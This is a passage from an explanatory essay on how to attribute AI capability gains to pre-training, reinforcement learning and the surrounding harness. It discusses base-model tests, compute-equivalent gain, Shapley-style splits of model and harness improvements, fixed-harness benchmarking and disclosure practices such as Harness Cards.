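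Researchers compared base models with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with many attempts, sometimes hundreds, the base models solved more of the problems at least once. The researchers concluded that the training made good solutions more likely but did not teach the models to solve new kinds of problem, and that it may have narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

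A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves one of them on 60 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 30 per cent. But if each model gets 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving each one and will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

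Critics of the paper argued that a base model can get the right answer by luck, especially if the answer is a small whole number. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. On that measure, models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of base models even with many attempts. Yue's team had already read samples of the reasoning and found some valid solutions, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the base models' right answers.

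Others argued that the training in question was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. Their model then solved some problems that the base model never solved, even with many attempts. The base model might still have a tiny chance of solving them, too small to show up in any practical number of attempts. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such a small chance counts as an ability.

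OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has described the company's work in terms closer to Yue's. He writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that early reasoning research in 2023 was about "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". In his later post on perplexity, he says that the many other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pre-training. He also proposed that companies limit their progress in pre-training for safety, which makes more sense if most of the ability comes from pre-training.

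Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable matters less to someone using a chatbot. A base model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts is of little use without a reliable way to identify the correct answer. If reinforcement learning raises that to 30 in 50, it has changed the model a great deal in practice, even if the base model could already produce every one of those solutions. The gain also comes from changes to the weights, so it counts as an improvement in the model rather than the harness.

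Most of the experiments in this dispute tested small open-weight models on mathematics and programming problems. They provide little evidence about what months of reinforcement learning add to the largest models, particularly on tasks that take hundreds of steps.

### Expressing a gain as extra training

It is hard to compare a better harness with a better model in benchmark points, because a gain of five points is easy on some tests and very hard on others. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement.

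Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation adds ten points to a model's score on a test, and a new tool adds seven. Getting seven points from training alone would take about five times the computation (10^0.7), so the tool's compute-equivalent gain is about five.

Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results for tools, prompting methods, agent software, ways of choosing among several answers, and training on better data. Most of these enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The estimates cover models from 2023 and earlier, many of which had no built-in reasoning or tool use, so they are not a reliable guide to current models that have learned some of these techniques in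 training.

Their list also mixes changes to a model's weights, such as fine-tuning it to use a browser, with changes to the software around it, such as taking a vote among its answers. A fivefold gain from "enhancements" therefore can't be attributed entirely to software around an unchanged model.

When a test is nearly solved, a small improvement can have a large compute-equivalent gain. Meta used about 4.4 times as much computing time to train the largest Llama 3.1 model as the next largest, according to figures in Guo and colleagues' survey. The largest model scored only 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, nearly all of which the smaller model could already solve. A prompt that added 1.7 points to the smaller model's score would have a compute-equivalent gain of 4.4 on that test, and possibly much less on a harder one. The measure is meaningless for a question about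 today's share price, because no amount of extra training could supply the answer.

Gains from two techniques don't necessarily multiply. If a calculator and a majority vote each give a fivefold gain but correct mostly the same arithmetic errors, using both will give far less than a 25-fold gain.

### Progress with the base model held constant

A newer paper, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), estimates how much models improve when their base models stay equally good at predicting text. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the log-perplexity of their base models, adjusting for differences in tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity.

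Finished models built on base models with equal log-perplexity gained 6.9 index points a year, while the best open-weight models overall gained 13.3. Progress at a fixed level of text prediction was therefore 52 per cent as fast as progress overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Measuring prediction on code, web pages or other text gave about the same result, which makes Ord's objection to OpenAI's data somewhat less worrying.

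The 52 per cent can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because the release date stands in for everything other than text prediction that improved over time, including longer reasoning and better training examples. Some developers also train their models on the output of stronger ones, which could raise scores without a better base model. With only 19 models from an 18-month period, it is also hard to separate the effects of two things that improved together.

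Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models. A single figure probably wouldn't hold even for OpenAI alone, because its base models barely improved at predicting text for almost three years and then improved very fast.

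## What tests of the bare model can and cannot show about progress

Log-perplexity, the measure OpenAI published, is one of several ways to test a base model before post-training. Developers use such tests to monitor a training run and to decide which base model to put through expensive post-training. No search engine or interpreter can raise the score, so the tests can track progress in the model separately from progress in its tools. But users never talk to the base model, so its score matters to them only if it predicts what the finished model can do.

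### How to test a model that does not answer questions

Testers get a base model to answer a question by putting a few solved examples before the question, a method called few-shot prompting. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses three examples for most of its questions. Such a prompt might contain three multiple-choice questions, each followed by "Answer:" and a letter, and then a fourth question followed only by "Answer:", so that the natural continuation is a letter.

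The testing software can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and count the highest as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write the letter. If the probabilities are 0.20, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, the choice is B. Some models favour a particular letter whatever the question, so Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, ask each question several times with the options in rotated positions and combine the results.

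For longer answers, testers can measure the probability a model assigns to a text known to be correct. Yu and colleagues use bits per byte, which is the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, divided by the length of the text in bytes. Suppose one model has a single token for "chocolate" and gives it a probability of 0.40. The sum is then 1.32 bits, or 0.147 bits for each of the word's nine bytes. Another model splits the word into two tokens, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.80. Their product is also 0.40, so the bits per byte are the same, whereas an average per token would make the second model look twice as good.

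### How well base-model scores predict later results

The usual tests of base models often predict poorly how the finished versions will perform. Qin, Xi and colleagues compared base models' scores with the finished versions' results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but their finished versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on school word problems and short programming exercises were also only weakly related to the SWE-bench results. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weak relationship between knowledge tests and the quality of medical advice after instruction tuning.

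Yu and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, compared ten base models with their finished versions. The table gives the rank correlation between each base-model test and the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test of the base model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
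| Write a short function (HumanEval) | −0.39 |
| Write a short function (MBPP) | 0.09 |
| Solve contest problems (LiveCodeBench) | 0.46 |
| Predict a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 0.76 |
| Complete code in a larger project (RepoBench) | 0.83 |
| Pick the edit that works from four | 0.87 |
| Continue an agent's run, up to 32 attempts | 0.95 |
| Bits per byte of the edit that works | 0.96 |

With only ten models, chance could easily produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.65 and 0.65, so the negative figure for HumanEval doesn't show that a higher score predicts a worse finished model. MBPP's problem is probably that the models' scores are too close together. They range from 67 to 86 per cent, while the finished versions range from 39 to 81 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

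Yu and colleagues devised the last three tests themselves. They replayed successful runs by frontier models and ran the project's tests after every change to the code, treating the first change that made the tests pass as the decisive one. They then gave a base model everything that came before that change and measured whether it could choose, write or assign a high probability to an edit that works. Li, Ma and colleagues took a similar approach to ordinary prose. They checked whether a base model gave more probability to a good response than to one of about the same length that broke some stated requirements, and the results correlated with later performance at above 0.9.

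So testing a base model can show a lot about how its finished version will rank, if the test resembles the work the finished version will do. This helps developers choose between base models. It's less useful for comparing models from 2023 with those from 2026, because the popular tests with long published histories are often poor predictors.

### When a zero measures the format

Yu and colleagues also tested six base models on whole SWE-bench tasks in an ordinary harness. Five solved none of the tasks. The sixth, a Qwen model, solved 20.2 per cent, but its finished version ranked fourth among the six finished models.

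A harness designed for base models gives a very different result. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) present the task as a log for the model to continue. The log's first three steps come from another model's run and were checked to make sure they don't reveal the solution. If the base model repeats itself or submits without editing anything, the harness gives it one hint. With this setup, the same Qwen base model solved 34.2 per cent of the tasks using an adapted SWE-agent and 39.2 per cent using an adapted OpenHands.

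The layout of the log alone made a large difference. On 100 of the tasks, this model, with identical weights, solved 4.3 per cent when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33.0 per cent when the log combined ordinary headings with tags around the commands. Even a test of the bare model therefore depends on the set-up around it, and a bad set-up can make the model score far below what it can do.

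Qin, Huang and colleagues used their method to follow one model through pre-training. In the later part of three training stages, its average on conventional tests changed by +0.25, +0.09 and −0.13 points, while its SWE-bench Verified score rose by 2.2, 4.4 and 1.1. In another stage, which had more question-and-answer text and no records of agents at work, the conventional average rose more. The biggest jump, from 10.2 to 27.3 per cent, came when the developers added such records to the training text and lengthened the context at the same time. Someone watching only the conventional average could have missed much of this progress.

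### What post-training adds to the prediction problem

Two base models with similar scores can perform very differently after post-training. In Qin, Huang and colleagues' tests, the Qwen base model solved 34.2 per cent of the tasks and the MiMo-V2.5 base model solved 37.7 per cent. Their finished versions solved 49.4 and 74.0 per cent in the original SWE-agent. The finished models were much more likely than the base models to revise their work after a failed test and to submit it at the end. Post-training seems to have made them more reliable at a way of working that the base models already showed in part.

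But the 25-point gap between the finished models may come partly from the harness. Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2 per cent for the same finished Qwen model, 20 points higher than its score in SWE-agent.

When several base models receive identical further training, differences in their scores cannot come from differences in post-training. Yu and colleagues trained three base models this way, and the models scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 per cent, ranking in the same order as the companies' own finished versions. *No Second Run* (2026) reports a similar result on general benchmarks, where a model that ranked second before light fine-tuning also ranked second after it. A strong base model's advantage carries over when the post-training is the same, but competing companies use different post-training.

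More pre-training can even make the finished model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a small model, OLMo-1B, scored over 2 per cent lower after instruction tuning if it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They argue that this happens because long pre-training makes the weights more sensitive to any later change.

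There is also evidence that simple questions can predict agents' scores quite well. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE: A Proxy for Agentic Capability Evaluation*, selected 100 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks because models' scores on them tracked their scores on four agent benchmarks. For models left out of the selection, the predictions were off by less than 4 points on average and ranked about 85 per cent of pairs of models correctly. All 14 models could already work as agents, so the result is only weak evidence about base models. It does suggest that a test without tools can track agent performance if someone picks the questions for that purpose. It is uncertain whether the same 100 questions would predict scores as well for a new kind of model.

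### Three quantities that people call a model's score

Testing models in a fixed harness shows whether a new model does better than an old one when everything else stays the same. This is the fairest measure of a change in the weights, but it can understate what users can do with the model. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 was a fair comparison with other models in that harness, but a poor estimate of what the model could do with its earlier reasoning available.

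A model's potential is how well it can perform in the best system anyone could build around it. Companies planning products want to know this, and so do people worried about misuse, since a determined attacker won't keep to a standard harness. Nobody can measure it directly. The best score so far is only a lower limit, which a better harness may raise with the same weights. Treating that score as a property of the model also credits the model for other people's software and for extra computation.

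Testing the product shows what most users want to know, which is whether it does the work they pay for. But the product's quality depends on default settings, usage limits and routing as well as on the model, so a change in quality doesn't by itself show that the model has changed. For example, Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 and then better again with the same weights.

A benchmark score is also a weak measure of usefulness. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed fixes from five models. They judged that many fixes that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to add to the project. The review covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, though METR found that pass rates on this sample were representative of the full benchmark.

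Zhang and colleagues complain that people interpret the same score in incompatible ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a property of the whole agent. They consider only the last interpretation well defined. They are right about scores with an undisclosed harness. But when two models are tested in the same harness, the difference between their scores measures something about the models, though only in that harness.

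### Gemini's 32 answers

When Google launched Gemini in 2023, it compared test scores obtained by different methods. It reported 90.04 per cent for Gemini on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4's 86.4. According to Zaharia and colleagues, Gemini's score came from sampling 32 reasoned answers to each question. If enough of them agreed, the software returned the most common answer, and otherwise it used an answer written without reasoning. GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five solved examples, and Gemini scored 83.7 per cent when it was also given five.

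The change of method therefore raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points, moving it from 2.7 points behind GPT-4 to 3.6 points ahead. The 90.04 per cent was evidence of what a system built on Gemini could achieve when it generated 32 answers per question. It wasn't evidence that Gemini was a better model than GPT-4, because that comparison requires testing both models the same way. It also didn't measure how well Gemini performed in an ordinary chat, if the chatbot answered each question once.

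### Trott's case for precise credit

Sean Trott argues in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* that a language model connected to a calculator or search engine is a different system from the language model alone, and that people who say "language models can do arithmetic" should specify which system they mean.

One of his reasons is practical. If a developer reads that language models are good at arithmetic and builds a maths tutor from one without a calculator, the tutor may make mistakes. The other is scientific. Psychologists disagree about whether exposure to language is enough to learn to track what other people believe. If a network trained only on text can do it, that supports the view that language is enough, but the support is much weaker if the network needs a separate memory program to succeed.

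Trott quotes the linguist Tal Linzen, who warned of "terminological creep" and would reserve "language model" for systems trained only to predict text. That definition excludes a model with a Python interpreter, but it also excludes nearly every model people now use, because they have had post-training. It is therefore of limited help in discussing chatbots.

It is also hard to say what belongs to the larger system, such as whether a chatbot that can search the web includes the whole web. Trott compares this with a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man with a poor memory writes everything down in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there. They argue that the notebook is part of his mind. Trott suggests only listing the components that produced a given behaviour. For an answer based on a web search, these would be the model, its tool calls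 and the pages it opened.

This is good advice, and the traced request about multiplication and share prices shows that it can be followed. But you can't tell from a list of components how much each contributed. Post-training makes their contributions even harder to separate, because the skill of writing a good search query is in the model's weights but has no effect without a search engine.

### Why a gain has no unique split

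Suppose a company replaces both its model and its harness, and the product's score on a test rises from 40 to 70. The company also tests two combinations it never sold: the old model with the new harness, and the new model with the old harness.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 60 | 70 |

If the harness changes first, it adds 15 points (40 to 55) and the model adds 15 (55 to 70). If the model changes first, it adds 20 (40 to 60) and the harness adds 10 (60 to 70). Averaging the two orders gives 12.5 points for the harness and 17.5 for the model. Economists call these averages Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them for dividing a group's winnings.

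Separately, the two changes raise the score by 15 and 20 points, but together they raise it by only 30, not 35. One explanation is that either change alone is enough to fix some tasks. For example, the new harness might catch a mistake that the old model makes and the new model doesn't. Both changes should get some credit for those tasks, but the four scores don't determine how much. The average divides the overlap equally, which is a reasonable convention.

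The other numbers are also useful, because a company changing only its model or only its harness needs them rather than the averages. A company that already has the new model and is deciding whether to pay for the new harness should expect to gain 10 points from it. A company that has the new harness and is considering a return to the old, cheaper model should expect to lose 15 points.

The split between model and harness also depends on the unit. The same scores expressed as failures are 60, 45, 40 and 30. The new harness removes a quarter of the failures with either model, and the new model removes a third with either harness. As a proportion of failures, each change has the same effect whichever is made first, so there is no overlap to divide between them.

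Sometimes neither change helps without the other. Suppose the new harness adds a search tool that only the new model can call, and the new model is otherwise no better than the old one. Either change alone leaves the score at 40, and both together raise it to 70. Averaging over the two possible orders still credits each change with 15 points. With a third change, such as taking a vote among several answers, there are six possible orders and eight combinations to test.

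Any claim that a certain percentage of a chatbot's improvement came from the model therefore needs a starting point, a unit, and either an order or a rule for averaging. Publishing all four scores is more informative than publishing a percentage.

### One fixed harness for every model

Published results rarely allow even a simple comparison of models. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier evaluations on their nine benchmarks and found only two benchmarks where anyone had run four or more of their selected models in the same harness.

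The simplest remedy is to run every model in one standard harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends this for comparing models and gives mini-SWE-agent as an example.

The main objection is that no harness is neutral. A harness's tools, instructions and way of shortening a conversation may resemble those one company used in training but not those another used. OpenAI raised this objection to the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3.

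Epoch AI replies that adapting the harness to each model has problems too. Testers may keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises, and the models become hard to compare directly. A company with more engineers would also get a better score for the same model.

Some evidence suggests that testing models in a fixed harness usually ranks them in roughly the right order. In Qin, Huang and colleagues' tests of six base models, the rankings in SWE-agent and OpenHands had a correlation of 0.89. The only changes were that the top two models swapped places and so did the bottom two. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical model to separate the contributions of models and harnesses to scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The resulting estimates of the models' ability had a correlation of 0.974 with estimates from a single standard harness. This correlation is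 weaker evidence than it looks, because the average model had results in only about three harnesses, including the standard one.

A fixed harness is therefore good at separating strong models from weak ones but unreliable for comparing models of similar ability. The objection is strongest when the harness lacks something a model depends on. Publishing a second score from the developer's preferred harness, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, answers much of the objection.

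### Crossed designs and disclosure

Zhang and colleagues accept testing models in a fixed harness as a valid method. They also propose a crossed design, which runs each model in each harness. The smallest version is the two-by-two table above, with the same tasks, time limits and scoring in every cell. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much scores vary with the model and with the harness, and how often two models swap rank between harnesses. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a crossed design for agents that do scientific work, and remarks that researchers rarely establish how much of a gain comes from each part.

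This method is expensive because every extra harness means running all the models again. Kapoor and colleagues' runs cost about $40,000. The result also holds only for the models and harnesses in the table, as the conflicting variance ratios from earlier experiments show.

Disclosure takes less work. Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the software around the model under seven headings: where the agent's code runs and with what limits, its tools, what enters the context window, the rules for retrying and stopping, what the software logs, how it checks results, and what the agent is allowed to do. A reader comparing two cards could see that one system checked every answer and the other did not, but couldn't tell how many points the checking added. Zhang and colleagues also concede that disclosure alone may not stop a company from picking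 the harness that makes its model look best.

The card should also identify the exact model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without notice but keep its name, and that services offering many companies' models may run compressed versions under the same names.

### Cost and results without tools

Kapoor and colleagues report cost next to accuracy. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 and o4-mini both scored 30 per cent, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Their leaderboard marks the systems that no other system beats on both cost and accuracy, so a developer can ignore the rest. In most of their comparisons, a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy, so spending more didn't reliably improve the result.

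A cost column would also have shown the difference between Gemini's 32 answers and GPT-4's one. Dollar costs go out of date when companies change their prices, so token counts and model calls are worth reporting too.

Testing a chatbot with and without tools partly separates the model's contribution from that of the tools, at little extra expense. Comparing the two scores can reveal an improvement in the model that barely shows in the score with tools, as it did for GPT-5.2. But the test without tools may not measure a skill that users care about, such as knowing when to search.

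Even a no-tools score depends on the test settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports a comparison of standard testing programs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The programs differed in prompt wording and in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. One model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the configuration. If two companies each report their own score, a difference of a few points may come entirely from the settings.
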